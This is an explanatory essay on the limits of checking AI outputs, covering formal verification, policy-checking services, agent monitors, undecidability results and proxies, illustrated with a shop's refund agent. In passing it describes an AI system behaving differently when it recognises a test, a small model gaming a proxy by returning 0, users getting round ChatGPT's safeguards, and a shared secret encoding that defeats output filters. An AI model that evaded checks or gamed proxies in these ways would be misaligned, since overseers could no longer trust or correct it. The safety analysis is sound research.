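Some mathematical statements are also hard to check. Tan cites the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a Lean project to verify a recent result by Peter Scholze. Expert mathematicians needed a month just to translate the key theorem's statement into Lean. A short statement can also depend on long definitions, and a mistake in any of them changes what the theorem means.

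Later steps in a proof can expose a mistake in an intermediate statement, because they depend on it. Paraskevopoulou found the weakened statement in the CertiCoq proof this way. The final theorem has no later steps to test it, so people have to check its statement themselves.

The same applies to a verified program. Suppose the shop also writes its payment function, `pay`, in Dafny, with a precondition that the amount is above 0. If the postcondition of `RefundDue` guarantees only that the amount is at least 0, Dafny can't prove that the call to `pay` is allowed, and the developer learns that the postcondition is too weak. But if the postcondition guarantees an amount above 0 and no larger than what is left on the order, Dafny accepts the call, and customer 17 can still receive 50 euros for a 40-euro lamp.

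## Checking answers and actions against a formal model of the world

A postcondition such as `amount == price` describes values inside a program. The shop may also want to check whether its chatbot explains the refund policy correctly, or find the most an agent's refunds could cost. A solver can help with either only after someone has described the policy, or the relevant part of the world, in formal logic.

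### From a written policy to a verdict

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells Automated Reasoning checks, a service for policies. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes how it works. Suppose the shop's policy is to refund the full price of any item that arrives broken if the customer reports it within 14 days, and nothing after that.

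1. A language model splits the policy into passages and translates each one into variables and rules. Here the rules are

$$\text{broken} \wedge \text{days} \le 14 \Rightarrow \text{refund} = \text{price} \qquad\qquad \text{days} > 14 \Rightarrow \text{refund} = 0$$

2. The shop's staff can review the rules and test them on sample questions, but they don't have to.
3. When the chatbot answers a customer, three language models each translate the question and answer into premises and a claim.
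4. An SMT solver compares the three translations. By default, all three have to agree, or the verdict is "translation ambiguous".
5. The solver then works out whether the rules and premises force the claim, contradict it or leave it open.

| Answer | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Your 40-euro lamp arrived broken and you told us after 3 days, so you get 40 euros." | Valid | The rules force a refund of 40. |
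| "Your 40-euro lamp arrived broken and you told us after 20 days, so you get 40 euros." | Invalid | The rules force a refund of 0. |
| "Your 40-euro lamp arrived broken, so you get 40 euros." | Satisfiable | The refund depends on when the customer told the shop. |

Another verdict, "impossible", means the premises contradict the rules. The service only reports verdicts, so the shop's own software has to hold back an answer that fails.

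*PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) divides the work in a similar way to review confidentiality agreements against a company's negotiating policy. A language model answers narrow questions about each clause, and fixed rules decide whether the clause complies.

### How a translation goes wrong

Suppose the policy also opens with "Sale items are not refundable", and the promise about broken items comes several pages later. A person would read the promise as an exception. A model that translates one passage at a time may instead produce the rule

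$$\text{sale} \Rightarrow \text{refund} = 0$$

If a customer's sale lamp arrives broken and the chatbot correctly offers a 40-euro refund, the verdict is "impossible", because the rules now require the refund to be both 40 and 0 euros. If another customer asks whether the shop ever refunds sale items and the chatbot answers "No, never", the verdict is "valid", although the answer is wrong.

An and colleagues ran into the first problem with Ryanair's refund policy. The policy first denies refunds to passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, but later makes exceptions, such as for people the airline refused to board. The translation missed that exception, so a correct answer came back as "impossible". That verdict at least showed reviewers which two rules conflicted, whereas they would have no reason to check an answer wrongly marked "valid".

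The policy was also ambiguous. It offered a refund after a five-hour delay, but it was unclear whether passengers who travelled anyway could claim it, and only the airline can settle that.

Smaller mistakes can stay hidden for longer. If the model writes "days < 14" instead of "days ≤ 14", only the verdicts for reports made on day 14 change. Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, prove that when a faithful and an unfaithful formula get the same verdict, a test that uses only the verdict can't distinguish them better than chance. Their benchmark of 950 machine translations includes 260 such unfaithful formulas, but that proportion reflects how they built the benchmark and isn't an error rate. A model they trained to read the problem and the formula together ranked a faithful formula above an unfaithful one about 96% of the time. Translating formulas back into English,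 which had worked well in claimcheck's tests, scored only 58% on a related set, where guessing gives 50%.

*FOL-Proof* (2026) tries to certify the translation itself. It uses linguistic analysis to derive possible readings of a sentence, then certifies a formula that is logically equivalent to one of them. This assumes that each derived reading is one a person could intend. Even if that holds, it could certify the reading of the five-hour rule that the airline didn't mean. The August 2026 survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* lists proving a translation correct as an open problem.

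Some facts are missing from the formula. AWS's documentation, *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, warns that a student's claim to an extension might pass with a fake doctor's note if the policy has no variable for whether the note is fake. The false complaint about the lamp also passes, because the variable "broken" takes its value from the customer's message.

### What the 99% measures

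When AWS launched the service in August 2025, it claimed "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" (*Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*). It was still advertising the 99% figure in June 2026 (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney*).

The closest figure in An and colleagues' paper, written mostly by AWS staff, measures something narrower. They tested 563 answers to questions about 59 policy documents, three times each. Of these answers, 377 were right, and most of the others were right answers that the researchers had made wrong, for example by removing a condition. Nobody had reviewed the translated rules. In 1,689 decisions, the service approved right answers 169 times and wrong ones 10 times.

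An and colleagues define soundness as the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals, which gives 99.4%. A checker that never approved anything would score 100% on this definition. Meyer's measure, the share of passed cases that are good, gives 94.4%. The service approved only 14.9% of the right answers. An and colleagues report this too, and explain that their customers mainly want to know how likely any given request is to get a wrong approval.

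The last column of this table applies the formula for model judges to their counts, again assuming that 10% of answers are wrong before the check:

| Method | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Wrong share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, three translations must agree | 14.9% | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| AWS, one translation | 28.0% | 4.8% | 1.9% |
| LINC, an earlier research system that uses logic | 6.6% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
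| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a judge, with extended thinking | 55.0% | 8.8% | 1.7% |

The plain judge approved almost four times as many right answers as the stricter AWS setting, and its approvals were only slightly less reliable. But the judge can't supply the list of rules behind a verdict, or a worked case in which the answer would be wrong.

After reviewers spent several hours revising the rules for the Ryanair policy, the service approved 20 of 44 right answers, up from 11, and none of 18 wrong ones, down from 2. With only 18 wrong answers tested, the true rate of wrong approvals could still be as high as 15%. The reviewers had also run some of the test questions while revising the rules.

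AWS has since automated part of this work. *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announces a tool that changes the rules until they pass the customer's tests. If the shop has no test about broken sale items, no failed test will prompt the tool to repair that rule.

### Checking an agent's actions against a policy

A policy can also limit the order of an agent's tool calls. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) translates airline and retail policies into such limits. One airline rule requires the amount of every refund to come from an earlier lookup of the same reservation. Before acting, the agent writes a plan with branches for different results, and Dafny checks every path through it. During the task, a monitor blocks any call that would break a rule, and the agent can see from the plan what it can do instead.

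On 207 tasks with four models, agents using Soteria broke no rules, while agents using any of the four alternatives broke a rule in at least 7% of the tasks in every test. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 90.4% of the retail tasks with Soteria. Without any safeguard, it completed 53.5%, counting runs in which it broke rules. On long tasks with files and documents, no model completed more than 19% with Soteria.

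The monitor blocks exactly the violations that the researchers counted, so the count of zero follows from the design. They also had to correct some mistranslated rules and add missing ones while auditing the results. A similar rule for the shop would still let 80 euros through, because the order record also contains the order's total.

Mistranslation can also stop an agent from working. In *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), a model translated the instruction to authenticate the user before any action into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two lookups that perform the authentication. The paper's compiler checked each proposed rule against the list of tools, and repaired or rejected 37% of the airline rules and 13% of the retail rules for faults of this general kind.

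### Guaranteed Safe AI

These systems check what an AI writes or which tools it calls. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a three-part approach to guaranteeing what happens in the world as a result. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the model, or puts an upper limit on the chance that it doesn't.

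They argue that testing alone is too weak for dangerous systems. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A capable system might also recognise a test and behave differently during it. They compare AI systems with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and engineering theory later brought the collapse rate below 0.4%.

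The paper grades each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Part | Low level | Middle level | Top level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Specification (0–7) | 2: rules in English that a black-box AI interprets | 4: logic in which neural networks recognise some of the concepts | 7: everything that people might want, in all contexts |
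| Verifier (0–10) | 1: improvised tests | 4: an automated search for inputs that cause failures | 10: a proven limit on the chance of failure, with a proof that people can read |

Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. A level 8 verifier still runs tests, but it can calculate how much they leave uncovered. A model judge given the shop's policy in English would be at level 2 for the specification. The travel contract that accepts a model's hotel rating as fact is closer to level 4.

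However good the verifier is, errors in the world model limit the guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a proof that covers *n* steps supports a probability of safety of at least

$$(1 - \varepsilon)^n$$

If ε is 0.1%, that is 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000. Someone has to estimate ε from evidence about the world, because a proof can't supply it.

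Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the paper, had made a related case in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). Attackers have broken into formally verified software through weaknesses in the hardware beneath it, so Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs that also cover chips and sensors, including a guarantee that tampering will be detected. They would also replace neural networks, where possible, with ordinary programs that do the same job and are easier to verify. Their nearer-term examples include AI chips that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time, and DNA synthesis machines that cannot produce certain pathogens.

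### The case against world models

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that formal verification won't give strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats any time soon. A proof applies to symbols, and engineers can only estimate how well those symbols describe a physical system. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars, engineers used formal verification to show that certain internal faults wouldn't make its software fail, but they didn't prove that the rover would land safely. By one analysis, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk of failure on Mars missions.

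Biology is much harder to model than a spacecraft. To prove that a new virus is harmless, a verifier would need to predict what it does inside a human body over several years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares the required knowledge to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

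Human behaviour raises a different difficulty, because whether a chatbot's answer misleads anyone depends on people whom the developer can't identify in advance. Someone who receives the answer might ignore it, post it online or put it in a political speech. Even a genuine photograph can mislead in the wrong context.

Even a perfect model would need accurate starting measurements. Google researchers who mapped about a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data. The buyer of a DNA synthesis machine would also have to confirm that its circuits match those in the proof and that nobody has added a back door, which could require repeated physical inspections. A user who reaches an AI over the internet can't carry out such inspections.

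### Conservative bounds, narrow domains and monitoring

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing everything a person might do and requiring the specification to hold in each case, so that the world model doesn't have to predict what people will do. Such a conservative model often supports only a weaker guarantee. If the shop's model allowed every customer to lie, it could support a guarantee that false claims cost at most 80 euros on order 1043, since refunds can't exceed the order's total. It couldn't support a guarantee that every refund is for a real fault unless the agent paid nobody.

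Narrower questions can also be answered with less knowledge of biology. A synthesis machine that refuses to make the known pathogens on a fixed list only has to compare sequences, without simulating a body. This answers Dickson's objection for the listed pathogens, but not for new harmful sequences. Omohundro replied to Dickson that engineers can design systems to be provably safe, so they don't need a method that works for every system. He also expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. AI has gone well beyond that, as the Riemann proof shows, but this doesn't resolve Dickson's main objection, which is about the models that proofs start from.

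The third reply is to watch for departures from the model. A self-driving car can check whether the weather and traffic still fit the conditions that its proof assumes, and hand over to a simpler backup controller if they don't. This works only if the sensors can detect the change and a safe action is still available, so it wouldn't help after the release of a virus, which nobody can recall.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. This is less convincing, because an attacker needs a model good enough for only one plan, while the verifier's model has to cover every plan. Their broader point is stronger, that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world and a world model at least lets people examine them.

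Working examples come from domains where people can describe the relevant surroundings. The helicopter in the table comes from HACMS, a US military research programme. Ammann describes HACMS in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British programme on verified AI.

| Domain | What the model has to cover | Working examples |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Programs and their inputs | The verified seL4 operating-system kernel, which withstood attack tests on real systems, including a crewed helicopter |
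| Agents with fixed tools | Tool calls and records | Soteria, on benchmarks |
| Control of robots and drones | Motion in a known environment | Guarantees of avoiding collisions or staying within a safe region, according to the model |
| Self-driving on open roads | Sensors, weather and other road users | Proofs about parts of the system, none that the car won't crash |
| New DNA sequences | The human body | None |
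| A chatbot's influence on its readers | Human behaviour | None |

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began the programme in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple. It originally aimed to show AI working in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

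Both parts of the plan have changed. In November 2025 the agency cancelled an £18 million round of funding for specialised AI, because general models were gaining the necessary skills anyway (*AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*), and moved the money to software tools. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The first applications are therefore in cybersecurity, where verified software already has a track record.

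Ammann compares the most ambitious version of the tools to Codd's relational model and the SQL systems that grew from it. In the planned database, checking a constraint and checking a proof would be the same operation. For example, the database could reject a claim that a controller keeps a power grid stable if it came without a valid proof. The database would check new facts without rechecking everything already stored, and many AI agents could work on copies of the data at the same time.

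The May plan sets goals for this database but reports no finished demonstration. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight new projects, sharing £22 million, that will test whether AI can produce proofs for software and hardware in real use. Their goals range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. The programme runs until the end of 2027. Ammann expects trust to depend more on the specifications and assumptions as AI takes over producing the proofs, so some of the money funds tools that help people find hidden assumptions and missing cases.

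## What no check on an output can establish

Better specifications would stop many of the wrong outputs described so far, but they would leave some questions that no check on an output can answer. No algorithm can predict what every program will do. A checker that receives only one output can't compare it with what the same system would have written for someone else. A check on the refund record can't examine the lamp itself. And people disagree about what makes a reply kind or helpful, so there is no settled rule to check it against.

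### Predicting what a program will do

A checker can always decide whether a finished record follows a rule that a computer can evaluate. A program is harder to judge because it can run forever. Suppose a model writes a function for the shop that runs another program, *e*, and pays out 80 euros once *e* finishes. This function overpays if and only if *e* finishes. A checker that could decide for every function whether it ever overpays could therefore decide for every program whether it finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

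Rice's theorem extends this to almost every question about behaviour. Let *C* be a set of programs that depends only on what the programs compute, so that if two programs give the same results for every input, *C* contains both or neither. Then

$$C \text{ is decidable} \iff C = \emptyset \;\text{ or }\; C \text{ contains every program}$$

By Rice's theorem, if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property. The theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text. Type checkers avoid it by checking the text, so they reject an ill-typed line even in a branch that never runs.

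*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives a short program whose safety is an open question in mathematics. The program checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if one is not the sum of two primes, so it is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. In a test, it got past two million without finding an exception, but a later number could still be one. Watching a program can't always prove that it is safe, even though seeing it perform a forbidden action would prove that it is unsafe.

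Any sound checker also fails to approve some safe program that is only slightly longer than the checker itself. One such program passes its own code to the checker, performs the forbidden action if the checker approves, and otherwise does nothing. A sound checker never approves this program, because the program would then perform the forbidden action. The program therefore never does anything forbidden, so it is safe.

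A time limit makes the question decidable, because software can run the program in a sandbox until the time is up. But a program can run the checker on itself and, if the verdict arrives in time, do the opposite of what the checker predicted. A checker that is right about every program must therefore sometimes take about as long as the program is allowed to run.

Agents have finite limits too. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, model an agent whose context holds *L* entries, each a number from 0 to *B*. They ask whether it will ever request a program from a known class of dangerous ones. The agent can reach only finitely many contexts, so a simulation eventually gives the answer. But a verifier that can only test how the agent responds to different contexts needs at least

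$$(B+1)^L + L - 1$$

tests to be right about every such agent. With ten entries and numbers up to 999, that is more than $10^{30}$. Reading the agent's code or weights doesn't remove the difficulty. The problem is then PSPACE-complete, which means that it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows moderately with the input. Nobody knows a fast general method for such problems.

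### How conservative checkers cope

Working checkers don't try to sort every program into safe and unsafe. Let *O* be the set of programs that a checker has to accept, *A* the set that it does accept, and *P* the set of safe programs. Pérez-Acle shows that the checker can do its job if

$$O \subseteq A \subseteq P$$

and software can decide whether a program is in *A*. The shop could accept only refund functions that consist of lookups and arithmetic, without loops. It would reject some safe functions, but none that it needs.

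The Linux kernel's eBPF verifier admits only add-on programs that it can prove safe. Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs for its users, limits how much computation each transaction may use. With proof-carrying code, the supplier has to find the proof that the code is safe.

A crude rule can reject many harmless programs. Pérez-Acle classified every possible model of some very small systems and tested a rule that rejects any model containing the forbidden action. The rule accepted 71.9% of the safe models with three states and 47.3% of those with five.

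Programs that are hard to check seem to be rare unless someone designs them. Of 2.2 million random programs, about 1.6% were unsafe, and running each program for 128 steps exposed all the unsafe ones that Pérez-Acle could identify. But real programs are not random, and an attacker can delay the forbidden action until step 129.

### Which rules follow from other rules

Databases have a similar limit, but it applies to the rules rather than the rows. A functional dependency requires one column to determine another. For example, two rows in the shop's orders table with the same order number must have the same customer number. An inclusion dependency, such as a foreign key, requires the values in one table's columns to occur in another's.

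Rules of these two kinds can imply others that nobody declared. The composite key requires every pair of order and customer in the refunds table to appear in the orders table, where each order has only one customer, so two refunds on the same order always have the same customer.

*The Implication Problem for Functional and Inclusion Dependencies*, a 1983 MIT report by John Mitchell, shows that no algorithm can decide in general whether a set of such rules implies another, even if only finite databases are considered. The problem is decidable if every inclusion dependency covers a single column, as the plain foreign key does, but not if they may cover two, as the composite key does.

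The shop's database can still enforce its rules, because it only has to test each declared rule against the rows it has. The limit affects design tools that look for redundant rules. They have to either restrict the kinds of rules they accept or sometimes give no answer.

### Watching a single run

A monitor doesn't have to predict anything. It watches a program or an agent and stops it before a step that would break a rule. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000), Fred Schneider shows that such a monitor can enforce a rule only if three things are true:

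- The rule judges each run by itself, without reference to other runs.
- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can repair it.
- Every violation shows after a finite number of steps.

A rule such as "refunds on an order never exceed its total" is a safety property, because a violation happens at a particular payment and no later step undoes it.

"Every customer eventually gets an answer" is not a safety property, because an agent that has ignored a message for a year might still reply tomorrow. Adding a two-day deadline makes it one, and a monitor can detect when the agent misses the deadline. But stopping the agent then doesn't answer the customer, so the monitor has to alert someone.

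Software can enforce more rules if it can delay actions as well as block them. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Shawn Ray (2026) considers the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. If a gate allows a payment, the confirmation may never come, but if it blocks the payment, it also stops agents that would have confirmed. A queue like the one in Atomix could hold the payment until the confirmation arrives, if the confirmation doesn't depend on the payment.

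### Comparing several runs

Some properties belong to a system as a whole, and no single run can break them. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, give the example of a mean response time below one second across all runs. One slow run is acceptable if slow runs are rare. They call such properties hyperproperties and define them as conditions on the set of runs a system can produce.

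Equal treatment is another example. Suppose the shop lets customers pay in instalments, and its agent decides on their applications. Let *T* be the set of the agent's possible runs, *F*(*t*) the applicant's finances in run *t*, and *D*(*t*) the decision. Equal treatment then means

$$\forall\, t, t' \in T: \quad F(t) = F(t') \;\Rightarrow\; D(t) = D(t')$$

The output "application refused" is unfair only if the agent would have approved another applicant with the same finances, and a check on that output alone can't establish whether it would have.

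Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, prove a general version for rules about which information an agent may use. A monitor that checks one run at a time and never raises a false alarm catches no violations. A run can't disagree with itself, so any run taken alone complies, and flagging it would be a false alarm.

In their example, a scheduling assistant may reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. If the assistant offers different times when the user has a confidential interview than when the user has an ordinary meeting, the times reveal something about the reason. Nine language models approved nearly all actions when they judged each one separately, but flagged the problem when they could compare two runs. None of the six guardrail systems that Pandey and colleagues surveyed makes such comparisons.

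The shop can submit the same application under two different names and compare the decisions. If the name changes the decision for one application in a hundred, testing about 300 applications this way gives a 95% chance of finding at least one case. A model that samples its output may also decide differently by chance, so the shop would have to submit each application repeatedly under each name to tell the two causes apart.

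Removing the name before the model reads the application is more reliable, because the decision then can't depend on the name. Other details, such as the applicant's address, can still hint at the same things a name does. Someone has to decide which details may count, and Pandey and colleagues note that this can take substantial human judgement.

### Are filters for model outputs impossible?

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue that filtering a language model's outputs by meaning can be an undecidable problem. Their proof concerns filters that allow or block programs according to what the programs do. Such a filter has to decide a behavioural property of arbitrary programs, which Rice's theorem shows is impossible. The proof assumes unlimited memory and a filter that always gives the right answer. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem "does not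 technically apply" to real computers.

A summary box in the 2024 version, *Position* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), extends the claim from programs to text in general. This is true in one sense, because text includes code, so a filter that was right about every text would be right about every program. But the proof shows nothing about text that isn't code. For example, whether a reply to customer 17 contains customer 52's address doesn't depend on whether some program finishes.

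Their other theorem does apply to outputs of limited length. Suppose the user and the model share a secret code in which a harmless sentence stands for a forbidden text. A filter that gets only the sentence can't tell whether it is in code. If any sentence might be in code, a filter that must block every coded version of a forbidden text has to block everything or allow everything.

This theorem assumes that the model can apply any encoding the user describes, and that the filter checks the output without the rest of the conversation. Glukhov and colleagues say the strict result would not cover a filter that also checks the user's messages. They add that real attackers usually can't tailor an encoding to the outputs a filter permits.

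A filter can be useful without being right about every possible text, so neither theorem rules out useful filters. The shop can measure how many bad outputs its filter catches and how many good ones it blocks, as it would for any model judge. It can also limit what the model may write. A refund record with only an item and a quantity leaves almost no room for a hidden message. Glukhov and colleagues describe restricting outputs to a pre-approved set, which makes the model less useful. Their results do rule out a guarantee that a filter on free text will stop every determined user.

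### A consistent record can be false

A forty-euro refund for an unbroken lamp satisfies every type, key and policy rule in the shop. C. J. Date, author of a standard database textbook, distinguished consistency from correctness. Consistency, in Codd's sense, means satisfying the declared rules, while correctness requires the records to be true. If the rules are right, an inconsistent database must contain something false, but a consistent one may too. Records in the extraction benchmarks, for example, fitted their schemas but held wrong values.

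In documentation from the database company Teradata, a table's internal predicate consists of its columns and their constraints, and its external predicate is what the table represents in the real world. For the refunds table, the internal predicate requires a positive amount and an existing order. The external predicate might be "the shop owed this customer this amount". The database can test only the internal predicate.

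Better rules can't solve this problem. As in Chen and colleagues' argument about checks with incomplete information, a check gives the same result whenever its inputs are the same. If the customer would send the same message whether or not the lamp was broken, the shop's records are the same in both cases, so a checker must approve payment to both the honest customer and the dishonest one, or to neither. This applies to a foreign key, an SMT solver and the most capable language model. Even a perfect world model would have to rely on the customer's message for the state of this particular lamp.

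Missing rows raise a related problem. Under the closed-world assumption, which Raymond Reiter described in 1978, any statement that doesn't follow from the database counts as false. This works for authoritative tables, such as the shop's own refunds.

Now suppose the shop also stores the damage reports its delivery company sends. Under the same assumption, a parcel without a report counts as undamaged, so the shop would refuse honest customers whose courier noticed nothing. It should instead treat a missing report as "unknown", so it still has to find out whether the lamp was broken.

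### Photos and signatures

The shop can ask for evidence that an honest customer can supply more easily than a dishonest one. It then checks a document instead of trying to settle the question about the lamp directly. Pérez-Acle recommends requirements of this kind, such as that an agent must publish a signed statement before it acts, because one can verify from a finite record that the agent has done so.

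A digital signature proves that a manager approved a refund, because signing is how the manager approves it. But if a courier signs a statement that the lamp arrived broken, the signature proves only that the courier made the statement. The shop is then relying on the courier's word instead of the customer's. That is reasonable if the courier gains nothing by lying, but even an honest courier could be wrong if they never opened the box.

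Asking for photos can reduce fraud without proving that any single claim is true. Suppose that 5% of complaints about broken lamps are false, and that asking for a photo stops 80% of the false ones but also causes 10% of honest customers to give up and lose their refunds. The false share of the claims that the shop pays then falls from 5% to 1.2%.

Having the lamp sent back for inspection would give better evidence, but this would check the lamp, not the output, and it may cost more than it saves. On the same numbers, false claims for a 40-euro lamp cost the shop an average of 2 euros per complaint, which is probably less than the return postage.

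### Properties that people do not agree on

An inspection can settle whether the lamp is broken. But reasonable people apply different standards when they judge whether a reply to the customer is kind or helpful or shows good judgement, so no inspection can settle those questions. Franco and Gershenson make the same point about danger when they say that Alice may consider a program safe if it harms Bob but not her, though Bob will disagree.

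Disagreement also limits how well any checker can score. Suppose two members of staff label replies as helpful or unhelpful, and disagree about a share *q* of them. On each disputed reply, a checker's verdict matches one person and contradicts the other. Its average agreement with the two is therefore at most

$$1 - \frac{q}{2}$$

If two people judge the same replies and disagree about 20% of them, a checker can match their judgments at most 90% of the time on average. A checker that always matches one person's judgments applies that person's standard.

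Developers usually choose a proxy, something software can measure that tends to accompany the quality they want. The shop might require a reply to include the order number and an apology and to be under 100 words. "We are sorry about order 1043 and value your feedback" meets all three conditions but doesn't help the customer. Customer ratings are a better proxy, but an agent that paid every claim in full would probably get excellent ratings.

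Proxies become less reliable when software selects outputs for meeting them. Retrying until a reply passes, or training a model to pass, favours whatever passes most easily. The small model in Tan's thesis learned to return 0 for this reason. The shop can still use a proxy as a minimum requirement. It can reasonably reject a reply about the wrong order, but a reply with the right order number may still be unhelpful.

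### Adding more rules

Developers can often get around these limits by specifying more. Requiring the refund to equal the item's price blocked the 50-euro refund that an upper limit had allowed. Adding a deadline made it possible for a monitor to check that "every customer gets an answer". A 14-day limit on complaints removes the need to argue about what counts as a reasonable delay.

More detail doesn't always help, though. "This function never overpays" is already precise, but Rice's theorem still applies to it. The shop can get around the theorem by accepting only simple functions, but not by describing overpayment more fully. If the shop adds a field for how the lamp broke, a dishonest customer can lie there too. A longer definition of politeness makes the shop's decisions more uniform, but customers may still find the replies rude. Each new rule can also exclude a right answer, as the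 narrow refund schema did with the 30 euros for late delivery.

### What can enforce each property

| Property | What can enforce it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The amount is a whole number. | A schema, during generation | Whether it is the right number |
| The order belongs to customer 17. | A composite foreign key | Whether the customer meant that order |
| Refunds never exceed the order's total. | A running total with a CHECK constraint | Whether the shop owed them |
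| The amount equals the recorded item's price. | A lookup or a refinement type | Whether that item is the damaged one |
| A function never overpays, whatever the input. | A proof about that function | Whether the specification defines overpaying correctly |
| The agent sends nothing after the customer withdraws permission. | A monitor that can block messages | Whether the agent has another way to send them |
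| Every customer gets an answer within two days. | A monitor that alerts staff before the deadline | Whether staff then reply |
| Applicants with the same finances get the same decision. | Comparing many runs; for names alone, removing them from the input | Whether other details affect the decision |
| A summary agrees with the customer's message. | A model judge, with some errors | Which of its verdicts are wrong |
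| A manager approved the refund. | A digital signature | Whether the manager decided well |
| The lamp arrived broken. | An inspection; photos and reports give weaker evidence | Whether it broke before or after delivery |
| The reply is helpful. | Human review against a standard that the shop has chosen | Whether the customer shares that standard |
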